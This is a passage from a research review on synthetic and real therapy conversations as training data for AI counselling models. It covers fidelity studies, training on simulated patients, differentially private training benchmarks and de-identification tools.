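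### Better prompts and newer models

To test whether better prompts would correct the faults, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with an improved one for each fault. In one addition, they told the model that clients should not recover merely because the conversation was nearly over. In another, they told it that the client's next emotion should depend on the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message. They later repeated the experiments with three newer models.

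In the table, the figure before each arrow comes from the original prompt and the one after it from the improved prompt. Recovery starts at the client's first clearly positive message.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of recovery (0 = beginning, 1 = end) | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.56 |
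| Share of relief in the last fifth | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Later messages that stay positive | 41% → 46% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 28% | 24% → 27% | 53% |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Emotional coupling (bits) | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.019 |

With GPT-4o, the new prompts made the overall shape of the conversation more like ESConv's but barely changed the coupling, which rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. In the earlier example, that is the difference between a 52–48 split and a 53–47 split.

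The newer models are not clearly better than GPT-4o. Even with the original prompt, their simulated clients start to recover closer to the point where human clients do, but they lose the improvement more often than GPT-4o's clients. The point at which GPT-6.1 Sol's clients start to recover moved away from the human figure. Gemini's emotional coupling was higher than the other models' under either prompt, so the choice of model seems to matter more than the prompt's wording. Each figure comes from only 100 conversations, so the small changes could easily be due to chance.

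The experiments may also understate what a prompt can do. The researchers added each instruction to a long prompt that already set the message numbers for the opening, exploration and closing, and told the client to be sceptical of suggestions. A model cannot easily follow this timetable while letting the client's feelings depend on the counsellor. The prompt also asked for 60 to 80 messages, while ESConv's conversations average about 30. This length affects another of the paper's measures, the average fall in distress after each counsellor turn, because spreading the same total relief over twice as many turns halves the average. The measure stayed at 0.009 in GPT-4o's conversations, compared with 0.041 in ESConv.

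The paper overstates one gap between GPT-4o's conversations and ESConv. According to its summary of the prompt experiments, the two most common strategies account for 79.8% of GPT-4o's counsellor turns and 34.6% of ESConv's. But questions (23.8%) and affirmation (20.0%) together make up 43.8% of ESConv's. The 34.6% figure appears to be the total for affirmation and suggestions (14.5%), the two most common strategies in GPT-4o's conversations. The gap is still large after this correction.

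### Clients who explain too much

*CounselTraj*, also from November 2026, approaches the problem from the client's side. Qi and Inaba used a model to sort client messages into 14 types and compared synthetic corpora with KokoroChat's role-played sessions and AnnoMI. Some of the results, as percentages of client messages, are:

| Type of message | KokoroChat | AnnoMI | PsyDial | CACTUS | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
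| Simple answer | 16.5 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Brief signal such as "mm-hm" | 8.8 | 12.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Resistance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Positive emotion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Request for advice | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10.5 |

People playing clients begin with short answers, say more as the session develops, and become brief again near the end. Most synthetic clients give a full account at the start and then say less and less. Training on these synthetic clients gives a counsellor model few examples of how to draw out someone who starts with short answers like "not really".

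The PsyDial column is the most informative because it pairs counsellor turns from real sessions with clients written by a model. These clients still resemble those in the fully synthetic corpora, so they probably sound unnatural because of the model that writes them rather than because of poor synthetic counsellor turns.

The human figures are only rough targets. Japanese speakers are known for frequent listening signals, and AnnoMI records speech, so a real client typing in English or Chinese might send far fewer. The clients' original messages from PsyDial's sessions would have settled the question, but Qi and Inaba didn't have them.

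To improve the data, the researchers trained a small model on selected high-scoring KokoroChat sessions. It learned to plan a session as a sequence of moves, such as an open question, a hesitant answer and a reflection. A larger model then used these plans to expand short synthetic dialogues into full sessions.

Two judge models scored the results from 0 to 5. Dialogues that the larger model expanded without a plan averaged 2.43, and those it expanded with a plan averaged 4.24. Dialogues expanded with a plan made for a different client still averaged 3.41, so more than half of the gain came from having a realistic sequence, whether or not it suited the client. This suggests that the scores depended more on the overall structure than on whether each turn fitted the one before.

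Three psychology students preferred the expanded dialogues to the short originals in more than 70% of comparisons. The expanded dialogues won 28% of comparisons with counselling dialogues from professional books, tied 26% and lost 46%. The dialogues in the books are edited examples, not raw sessions.

### Videos and private trauma sessions

In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CACTUS with RealCBT, their own collection of 76 CBT videos from sites such as YouTube. They call the sessions authentic, but they checked the videos' credibility using view counts, likes and channel owners, which cannot show whether a client is real or played by an actor.

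They scored words with a dictionary that rates how pleasant, intense or controlled a word sounds, and tracked the scores through each conversation ten words at a time. Intensity varied much more in the videos than in CACTUS. Most of the clear differences were between the counsellors, with those in the videos varying more in both pleasantness and intensity. The two groups of clients varied about equally in pleasantness, which weakens the paper's conclusion that synthetic sessions fall short especially in the client's role.

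Wang and colleagues also report that the emotional curves of real and synthetic sessions correlate weakly. The curves of two real sessions correlate weakly too, so this is not evidence of a fault. Synthetic curves resembled one another slightly more than real ones did, which is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the paths of synthetic clients vary less.

The best set of human conversations for comparison comes from trauma therapy. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compares transcripts of 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure with 200 synthetic ones. The clients consented to the research, but the researchers cannot release the real sessions. The synthetic sessions come from a dataset introduced in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that dataset from 500 invented cases, each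 covering six phases of treatment.

BN and colleagues report a near-perfect match in turn-taking, with the speaker changing after 98% of synthetic turns and 99% of real ones. This match means little because the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker when preparing the transcripts, which makes almost any conversation alternate.

Turn length is more informative. Real turns averaged 69 words, with a standard deviation of 136, while synthetic turns averaged 23 words, with a standard deviation of 19. In a real session, a client reliving an assault may speak for several minutes without a break. The researchers attribute the shorter synthetic turns to limits on how much text a model can produce, but models can easily write several hundred words in one turn. The prompts or the model's tendency to keep a dialogue moving seem more likely causes.

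The synthetic therapists also often failed to monitor distress, which the treatment manual requires about every five minutes. In one example, the therapist interrupted the exposure in the middle of the memory to praise the client's "really powerful insight". The researchers collected such lapses as illustrations and did not count them.

*Thousand Voices of Trauma* had seven therapists rate two of its synthetic sessions. All seven found the client at least moderately engaged, but three called the session inappropriate and the other four called it only somewhat appropriate. So experts may find a synthetic client convincing and still object to the treatment.

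| Study | Human reference | A close match | A clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Paid peer supporters, typing | Positive endings in some corpora | Emotional coupling, range of strategies |
| Qi and Inaba | Acted sessions, typed and spoken | Hesitation in CACTUS | Short answers, resistance, session length |
| Wang and colleagues | Public CBT videos | Clients' range of pleasantness | Counsellors' emotional range |
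| BN and colleagues | Private trauma sessions | Readability | Turn length, distress checks |

These studies use different references and methods, but all find that synthetic sessions are smoother and more uniform than human ones. The exceptions mostly concern quantities that a prompt can set directly. PsychEval's clients change mood more often than ESConv's because they are prompted to. In Wang and colleagues' privacy study, simulated users prompted to treat personal details as private revealed about as much as the clients in the HOPE videos. Only the trauma study used confidential sessions with real clients, so the others cannot show how much synthetic dialogue differs from ordinary private therapy.

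### Models trained on simulated sessions

Fine-tuning on simulated therapy conversations made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, worse at answering counselling exam questions. Vu and colleagues trained seven versions of it, each on the SQPsych conversations written by a different model, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from mock exams for counsellors. The seven versions scored between 0.42 and 0.51, compared with 0.54 for Llama without fine-tuning.

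On some questions about CBT, however, the fine-tuned versions did better than the original model. In a blind comparison, therapists also preferred one version's replies to those of the original model and, though with many ties, to those of a model trained on Psych8k, a collection of real counselling exchanges that GPT-4 had rewritten. The Psych8k comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing simulated training data with real sessions. It is not a fair comparison, because Psych8k contains single exchanges that have lost much of their original wording. The test also used single replies, so it could not show whether either model can conduct a session.

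Vu and colleagues had both therapists and language models score the synthetic conversations. The models gave nearly perfect marks, while the therapists were more critical. Clinicians had helped write the criteria for the client, which described an ideal session where the client writes concise messages and takes part in closing the session. The criteria gave credit for hesitation, but a client who rambled and left abruptly would have lost points for realistic behaviour.

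Lee and colleagues trained their model, Stepper, on the PSY-STEP dialogues and tested it in sessions with clients played by GPT-4o. On a six-point scale for guided discovery, Stepper scored 5.00, compared with 4.63 for Camel, a model trained on CACTUS, and 3.94 for GPT-4o as the counsellor. But in Vu and colleagues' exam test, their version of Camel scored 0.35, far below the untrained Llama. The same training data can therefore appear to improve a model in simulated sessions but make it worse in an exam.

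### Practice with simulated patients

Simulated patients can also let a model practise instead of giving it a script to imitate. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 13,093 patient profiles. A second model played the patient, and a third scored each finished conversation on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which clinical supervisors use to rate CBT. The reward was

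reward = Σ *w* × (skill score / 6) − Σ *λ* × (safety violation)

Each *w* weights a skill, and each *λ* sets the penalty for one of four faults, such as giving medical advice or ignoring a crisis. For each patient, the model held four conversations, and training made the replies from the better-scoring conversations more likely.

Licensed clinicians then rated conversations without knowing which model had produced them. After training, the average skill score rose from 0.10 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. When a patient was afraid of journaling, the model might suggest breathing exercises before training, but afterwards it said that this sounded overwhelming and asked where in the body the patient felt the fear. Without the safety penalty, the rate of violations in the automatic scoring rose from 0.13 to 0.43, so training for skill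 alone did not make the model safe.

This is the strongest evidence that simulated patients can teach something, but it has several limits. The trained model only scored in the same range as larger general models that had just been given a prompt. Each session lasted ten turns, five for each speaker, while KokoroChat's conversations average 91 messages. A therapist with five replies has to hurry to set an agenda, explore a problem and assign homework, so the reward may favour hurrying. Huang and colleagues also dropped guided discovery from the reward because the clinicians disagreed too much about it. Real sessions would be especially valuable for teaching that skill.

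AMIE, the Google medical model that outperformed doctors in typed consultations with actors, learned from both simulated and real conversations. Its developers found that their transcripts of real visits covered too few conditions and contained interruptions, jokes and unexplained references. They added a simulation in which one model played a patient, AMIE played the doctor, and a critic given the correct diagnosis commented on the consultation. AMIE then repeated the consultation using the comments, and the developers trained it on the improved versions. The study did not separate the effects of the simulated and real conversations.

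### Good scores and low fidelity

None of these studies shows whether higher process fidelity in the training data produces a better AI counsellor. Gong and colleagues warn that a model may learn when clients recover without learning which replies help them, but they didn't train a counsellor on any of their corpora.

Camel's results suggest that a model trained on low-fidelity conversations can still score well. CACTUS has half of ESConv's emotional coupling, yet Camel, which was trained on CACTUS, outscored GPT-4o on most counselling skills. But the clients in that test were also simulated. If synthetic clients are generally cooperative and quick to explain themselves, a counsellor model trained on them will do well with similar clients but may struggle with a real person who keeps saying "I don't know".

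The Oxford medical study offers some evidence that simulated conversations can miss problems that occur in real ones. People in the study often failed to get the right answer from capable models, and tests with simulated users did not predict those failures.

CounselTraj comes closest to linking the two, because Qi and Inaba made their dialogues more like human sessions and then trained a model on nearly 11,000 of them. In sessions with simulated clients, their model scored 4.70 out of 5, while the best of nine existing Chinese counselling models scored 3.82. However, their model was built on Qwen3.5-9B, and the best existing one on the much older Qwen2-7B. Qi and Inaba did not test Qwen3.5-9B without the training, or with training on the original short dialogues, so the better starting model could explain much of the gap. On open-ended questions, their model did worse than the best existing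 one.

Realistic simulated clients probably matter more for reinforcement learning than for imitation learning. In imitation learning, the model learns only the counsellor's turns, so a client who recovers too easily after a good reply does limited damage. In reinforcement learning, the client's reaction changes the rest of the conversation, and therefore the reward. If the simulated client calms down whatever the counsellor says, the model can't learn from the reward what would calm a real one.

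Qi and Inaba already have most of what a direct test would need. They expanded the same short dialogues with no plan, with another client's plan and with a matching plan. Someone could train a copy of one model on each version, using equal amounts of data, and have clinicians compare how the three copies continue real sessions absent from their training data. If the copy trained with matching plans did no better than the one trained with borrowed plans, the turn-by-turn fit between client and counsellor would matter less than Gong and colleagues suppose.

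## Experiments with differentially private training

Differential privacy addresses one of the Therabot team's reasons for not training on its users' messages, the risk that someone could identify the participants. A developer trains on the real conversations but adds random noise during training, so the model reveals very little about any single conversation. But the noise also keeps the model from learning anything that only a few conversations have in common.

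### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy compares two training runs on datasets that differ in a single record, such as one client's session. As Sun, Schlegel and colleagues define it in *SynBench* (2025), a training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the record is the fire chief's therapy session, and that without it, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that mentions a warehouse fire when someone asks about his town. With ε = 1, including the session can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, because e¹ is about 2.7. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer limits the chance.

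Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. A process that published one randomly chosen session out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with δ = 1/10,000, so developers choose a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Epsilon also limits how sure an attacker can become. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the chief's session was in the training data, and then examines the model in any way they like. Ignoring δ, their confidence can rise to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) at most:

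| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 100 | About 10⁴³ | Practically certain |

Real attacks usually achieve far less than these worst cases, so an ε of 5 can count as strong protection in practice. Sun and colleagues cite the US standards institute NIST for this convention.

The differential privacy guarantee also covers anything later made with the model. A developer can therefore train a model privately on real sessions, use it to write synthetic ones, and publish any number of them without further loss of privacy. But the guarantee does not cover general truths. If a model learns that firefighters often sleep badly after a large fire, it has learned something about a fire chief whether or not his sessions were in the training data.

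Differential privacy also does not restrict the developer's own access to the sessions, so the developer still needs a legal way to obtain them. The method could help a finished model pass the European regulators' test for anonymity, although neither that test nor HIPAA sets an acceptable ε.

### How the noise enters

The usual method is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient, a list showing how far and in which direction to change each of the model's internal numbers. DP-SGD handles the gradients differently:

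1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C (clipping).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) writes the update as

new θ = θ − (η / B) × [ Σ clip(gradient, C) + noise ]

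where θ stands for the model's numbers, η for the learning rate and B for the expected batch size. Each update uses up some privacy, and an accounting procedure keeps the running total that becomes the final ε.

If *k* sessions in a batch share a pattern, they can push the model towards it by at most *k*C. The noise in that direction has a typical size of σC. Raising C increases the maximum push and the noise by the same factor, so how they compare depends only on *k* and σ.

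In a batch of 4,000 sessions with C = 1 and σ = 5, two sessions in which clients make the same unusual disclosure contribute at most 2, which is lost in noise of about 5. In practice they contribute much less, because each session's gradient reflects everything said in the hour. If 1% of each gradient points towards a given pattern, the two disclosures add up to 0.02, and a pattern in 400 sessions reaches 4, still below the noise. But if therapists answer a painful remark with a question in 3,000 of the sessions, the total is 30, and the model can learn the habit.

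More training steps make a pattern easier to learn, because the updates toward it add up while the noise partly cancels out. They also make a single session easier to detect, so the developer has to add more noise to keep the same ε.

### Message, session, client or therapist

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If a record is a message, the guarantee covers any single message from a client but not a secret repeated in twenty messages. If a record is a session, the guarantee weakens for clients who attend more than one. For a client with 44 sessions, the average in the archive behind *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics*, δ grows and an ε of 1 per session can become an ε of 44 for the client, which guarantees almost nothing.

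The developer can instead treat all of a client's sessions as one record and clip their combined gradient. Most clients would probably expect this protection, and it is technically possible. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) reports that McMahan and colleagues achieved guarantees for whole users, at an acceptable loss of accuracy, when they trained language models on data that stayed with its owners. But they needed many users. The archive with 44 sessions per client has only 37 clients, so a pattern could contribute at most 37C to an update, even if every client shared it.

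A therapist might also want protection, for instance against a model that reproduces her favourite phrases. Treating each therapist as one record would provide it, but there are fewer therapists than clients, and the developer wants to learn how therapists talk.

None of these choices fully protects people who appear in other people's sessions. If a dozen firefighters from the chief's town talk to therapists about the same warehouse fire, a privacy guarantee for each client still lets a model learn more about the fire than any one firefighter revealed.

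### Feldman's argument about rare cases

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that losing rare patterns can make a model less accurate. In his definition, a model memorises an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise. He points out that real data often has a long tail, with many kinds of case that are each very rare but together make up a sizeable share of the total.

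When a kind of case appears only once in the training data, the model cannot tell whether it is a fluke or the only specimen of something that will come up again. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise both. In Feldman's simplified setting, a model that fails to do this pays for it:

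extra error ≥ τ × (number of once-only examples it still gets wrong)

Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to any one kind seen once in training. Suppose an archive of 100,000 sessions contains 3,000 situations that occur only once, and each makes up about one in 100,000 future sessions. A model that learned none of them would get an extra 3% of sessions wrong. A strongly private model cannot avoid most of these errors, because under differential privacy no single session can change the model much.

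Some of the rarest remarks in therapy are among the most serious. A new mother might say that the baby in the cot isn't really hers, which can be a sign of postpartum psychosis, a medical emergency. If only one session in the archive contains such a remark, differentially private training will limit what the model learns from it, much as it would for a transcription error.

The argument is limited because Feldman's theory concerns classification, where each example has a correct label, whereas a conversation has no single correct next sentence. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites studies of both images and language as support for the theory, but says it is unclear how far the formal result applies to typical datasets. Pretraining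 data also includes text about postpartum psychosis, so a language model may lack only examples of how a frightened mother brings it up and what a therapist asks next. Clinicians can write those examples without using anyone's session.

### ContinuousBench

Early results with private text were encouraging. In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model with DP-SGD and used it to generate synthetic text. They found this text about as useful as text from a model trained without differential privacy. The approach became standard, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes private training and fine-tuning as the main methods for text.

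*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of such methods were too easy. A common task is to judge whether a film review is positive, which a modern model can do without further training. Other tests reward text that merely has the right style. Researchers also often used a strong model to write the data and a weaker one to learn from it, so the weaker model may have learned from the strong model's general ability instead of the private text.

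Their June 2026 benchmark uses questions that a model can answer only if it has learned from the training corpus. One corpus describes an invented world of Pokémon-like creatures, and the other consists of news articles published after the model's training ended. Each has about 200,000 training records. In the main test, every answer appears in about 200 records for the fictional world and at least 200 for the news, so a model does not need to memorise any single record. For example, 648 articles contain the answer to a question about who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan.

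The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model, on the corpus and had it write a synthetic version. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the synthetic text and asked it the questions. For the version with 4 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was:

| Training text | Fictional world | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The real corpus | 96.4% | 70.4% |
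| Synthetic, without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

The first row is the baseline that useful training has to beat. The baseline is close to zero for the fictional world because its creatures do not exist anywhere else. It is higher for news because a model can sometimes guess, for example by naming a well-known referee.

Synthetic text can evidently carry knowledge, since almost none was lost when training was not private. Differentially private training lost nearly all of it, even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. This happened even though the private runs used batches 16 times larger than ordinary training and more than five times the computation.

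The paper's figures for the private runs are inconsistent. At ε = 100 and ε = 10, its detailed tables give 3.8% and 2.9% for the fictional world, and 25.9% and 19.6% for news. The detailed news figures seem more plausible, because the paper's other news figures would mean that private training at ε = 10 made the model worse than no training. In both versions, private training falls far below the 70.4% that the model reached on real news.

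### How many records a pattern needs

Liu and colleagues found that private training began to help with a news question only when about 600 articles contained the answer. Their detailed tables show how accuracy rises with repetition:

| Articles containing the answer | Questions | No training | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | Real corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 200 | 560 | 14.1% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 70.4% |
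| At least 600 | 133 | 16.5% | 28.6% | 47.4% | 91.0% |
| At least 800 | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 88.9% |

The threshold would probably be different for therapy, but if it were 600 examples, a pattern would have to occur in more than a third of the sessions in an archive of 1,610. Talkspace, with 933,000 sessions in half a year, would have more than 900 examples of a pattern that occurs once in a thousand sessions. Differentially private training therefore suits the few companies with very large archives much better than it suits a university clinic.

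The benchmark also includes facts that appear in only one record, and the results for these complicate Feldman's argument. The model answered 5.0% of questions about them after ordinary training on the real corpus, compared with 0.8% after private training at either setting. In this experiment, privacy reduced accuracy on the rarest facts only a little, because the model had hardly learned them through ordinary training either. The large losses were among facts with hundreds of examples.

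To find out where the knowledge is lost, the researchers skipped the synthetic text and fine-tuned the model privately on the real corpus. This did only slightly better than training on synthetic text, so most of the knowledge is lost during private training itself. They suggest that clipping is partly responsible. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. As a result, the model mainly learns the more predictable parts of the text.

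### Private Evolution

Private Evolution avoids training on the private text. A model writes many candidate texts from a general description, and the software matches each private record to the candidate it most resembles. The software then counts the matches, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. The model rewrites those candidates in several ways, and the software repeats the matching.

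Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds at ε = 10 with a smaller Gemma model. A model trained on the results correctly answered 0.2% of the fictional-world questions and 9.2% of the news questions, slightly worse than the 1.0% and 9.6% it scored without training. Voting can only select from what the model is able to write, and the model had no information about the fictional creatures, so it made up its own, including one named Gemicolon.

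This weakness may matter less for teaching therapy skills than for teaching facts. If a model already knows how to do something and only needs to learn when to do it, as with the breathing exercises that chatbots rarely start, votes from real sessions might be enough to teach it the timing. The candidates would have to be replies to particular moments in a session, whereas the published test used whole articles.

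### Facts and conversational manner

ContinuousBench measures how well models learn facts, such as the name of a client's sister. A developer who trains a chatbot on therapy sessions mainly wants it to learn how therapists behave, such as asking before advising or giving a distressed client time with a memory. Therapists do these things in thousands of sessions, so the chatbot might learn them despite the noise added during private training.

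One result supports this hope. Liu and colleagues compared the style and structure of the synthetic texts with the real ones using MAUVE, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For the fictional world, the score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. For comparison, two halves of the real corpus score 0.87 against each other. The clipping explanation also predicts that common habits will survive better than names.

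On news, however, the same measure fell from 0.74 to 0.43, so private training does not always preserve style. The fictional articles follow a few set formats, while therapy sessions are probably at least as varied as news. A therapist's manner may also not count as style in this sense. A private model might learn that therapists ask short questions without learning when to ask them. A measure like MAUVE could easily miss the weak responsiveness that Gong and colleagues found in synthetic sessions.

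### Tests on clinical dialogue

The most direct test is *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), which trained Llama 3 8B on questions and doctors' answers from MedDialog, the collection from consultation websites. Some versions were trained only to imitate the doctors' replies. Others also went through a form of RLHF that treated the doctor's reply as better than one from a model told to answer as a non-expert. The private versions used DP-SGD at every stage, with ε from 1 to 7.

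In the table, perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the doctors' actual replies, so lower is better. The medical questions come from PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts. Three other language models judged the quality of the replies.

| Version | Perplexity | Medical questions right | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.3 | 55.4% | Not judged |
| Imitation, without privacy | 20.0 | 64.2% | 2.40 |
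| Imitation, ε = 7 | 24.3 | 55.0% | 2.48 |
| Imitation and RLHF, ε = 7 | 24.5 | 54.6% | 2.86 |

Differentially private training kept about three-quarters of the improvement in perplexity but none of the improvement on medical questions. The original model answered "yes" to nearly every question, and the privately trained versions mostly still did. This is roughly what one would expect if private training lets a model learn the style of the conversations but not the knowledge in them.

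The evidence for manner is still limited. A model can lower its perplexity just by learning how doctors on a website open and close their messages. Bhujel presents the score of 2.86 as a gain over training without privacy, but the judges did not score a non-private version with RLHF, so the fair comparison is between 2.40 and 2.48. The English exchanges in MedDialog are too short to show whether a private model learns to follow up. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for patients who wrote in several times, because each training example counted as a separate record.

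Bhujel's attacks did little better than chance against both the private and non-private versions of the models, and no version reproduced any of 25 strings planted in the training data, so the attacks cannot show how much the noise helped.

The closest test for counselling is *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Its chatbot, MindChat, was trained on 5,700 sessions written by language models and split among ten simulated institutions, which shared only noisy model updates. Four psychology postgraduates gave it an average score of 1.75 for counselling, compared with 1.27 for the model it started from. Because the sessions were synthetic, the study cannot show whether private training preserves a real therapist's manner. The paper calls its privacy guarantee "client-level", but the clients are the participating institutions,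 not people in therapy.

The stated ε of 1 is also doubtful. Xue and colleagues' formula sets the noise for a single update, but training ran for 100 rounds, which would raise ε to about 10 with the same noise. Noise of that size should have overwhelmed the updates, yet the model learned well. One attack could still tell sessions in the training data from other sessions almost as well as without the noise, scoring 0.72 instead of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. The experiments may have used less noise than the formula implies.

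Researchers could run a better test without confidential data by fine-tuning two copies of a model on KokoroChat's 6,589 role-played sessions, one with ordinary training and one with differentially private training. Both copies would then write the counsellor's next turn in sessions they had not seen. A counselling move that occurs in a tenth of the sessions would have about 660 examples, close to the threshold for news facts. Comparing common moves with rare ones would show directly which parts of a counsellor's manner private training preserves.

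### Shorter and less varied text

Differentially private training also affects how well a model writes. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five open models on sensitive texts and had them write new ones. The three corpora were verbal autopsies (interviews in which someone who knew a dead person describes the final illness), Reddit posts about suicide and mental disorders, and book summaries. The table gives average lengths in tokens for three of the models.

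| Corpus | Original texts | Generated without privacy | Generated with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal autopsies | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Suicide-related posts | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Book summaries | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 |

A verbal autopsy of 31 tokens is a sentence or two, too short to describe the course from first symptom to death. The texts also contained more grammatical errors. On a scale where 1 means no errors, scores for the generated Reddit posts fell from 0.54–0.59 to 0.44–0.53. The vocabulary became more repetitive too.

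Çano and Habernal then trained a classifier on the generated texts. At ε = 1, it still identified the cause of death in 84% to 87% of cases, almost as often as with non-private text. But on a task with 227 book genres, accuracy fell from 31–40% to about 10%. A therapy model trained on such text might likewise learn broad distinctions, such as grief from panic, but have trouble with finer ones, such as telling a client who is thinking from one who is withdrawing.

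### Text unlike the pretraining data

Sun and colleagues tested four differentially private methods on nine datasets from health, finance and law, with ε between 0.5 and 4. No method was best in every case. On a dataset about cancer research, one standard classifier scored 71.7 out of 100 when trained on the real text and 48.2 when trained on synthetic text from a model fine-tuned without differential privacy. With ε = 4, it scored 11.6, barely above the 9.1 for always guessing the most common category.

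The less a dataset resembled the models' probable pretraining data, the more quality fell. When the researchers exposed a model to some of the "private" text beforehand, its synthetic data became up to 3.4% more useful. Tests on public text may therefore make private training look better than it is, because the model has already been trained on some of the material. Confidential sessions are close to the worst case, since they are valuable because they were missing from pretraining.

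The two legal datasets contain asylum cases and EU legislation. These are public documents, so they give no direct evidence about lawyers' conversations with clients.

### Recent improvements

Several newer methods waste less of the privacy budget. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a second system to decide, during fine-tuning, how much to clip and how much noise to add in each part of the model. Across four models, this lowered perplexity by an average of 5.4% and improved performance on later tasks by 5.6%. *DP-SelFT* (2026) fine-tunes only selected layers, so the noise affects less of the model, and it consistently did better than existing methods with the same privacy guarantee. These gains are small compared with a fall from 92.5% to 13.7%.

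*DP-RFT* (2026) may be more promising for therapy. It uses noisy votes like those in Private Evolution, but as a reward for training the model. The model writes a text, the votes measure how closely it resembles the private records, and training makes well-rewarded texts more likely. The model can thus learn to write things it would not have written before, without processing a private record directly. The paper tests the method on news, medical abstracts and meeting transcripts. Only the transcripts are conversations, and they don't involve a client. The paper reports that the method closes the gap between Private Evolution and private fine-tuning, but that only brings it to about the level of the fine-tuning that did so badly on ContinuousBench.

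The most impressive scores come with a weaker privacy guarantee. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) collected nearly 11,000 Reddit posts about poverty and financial hardship, in which people often mention their health and families. Their method has a model write several vaguer versions of each post, picks one using noise, and has another model write new posts from it. In a comparison without the noise, a small model trained on the new posts predicted the next word of real posts better than one trained on Private Evolution's text. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the text, for example, the two models scored 32.8% and 19.9%.

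However, the formal guarantee covers only the step that picks a version. It doesn't cover the step that writes the vaguer versions directly from a person's post, or the later filter that compares the new posts with the originals. Sun and colleagues' benchmark excludes methods that rewrite private records one by one, because these either break the guarantee or need a much stricter form of privacy. If a clinic used such a method on therapy sessions, its clients' privacy would depend largely on how well a model had disguised their stories.

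## Studies of de-identified records and federated training

Differentially private training adds noise to hide each client, but the noise also reduces how much the model learns. Two other methods preserve more of the conversation. A clinic can remove identifying details and release the rest of the text. Or it can use federated training, in which it keeps the text, trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model.

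### How software finds and replaces identifiers

De-identification tools use rules to catch anything with a fixed format, such as a phone number, and lists to catch common names and places. Trained models use context, for example to tell whether "Grace" is a person or a quality.

Burkin's *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) combined rules, a model trained on hospital records and Google's Gemma 4 on a single workstation. In intensive-care nursing notes containing 889 identifiers, the combination missed 10, while an open model from Stanford and Penn missed 35. Only about 54% of the passages the combination removed contained an identifier. Without the hospital-trained model, that share rose to 83%, but about 31 identifiers were missed. When Gemma reviewed its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

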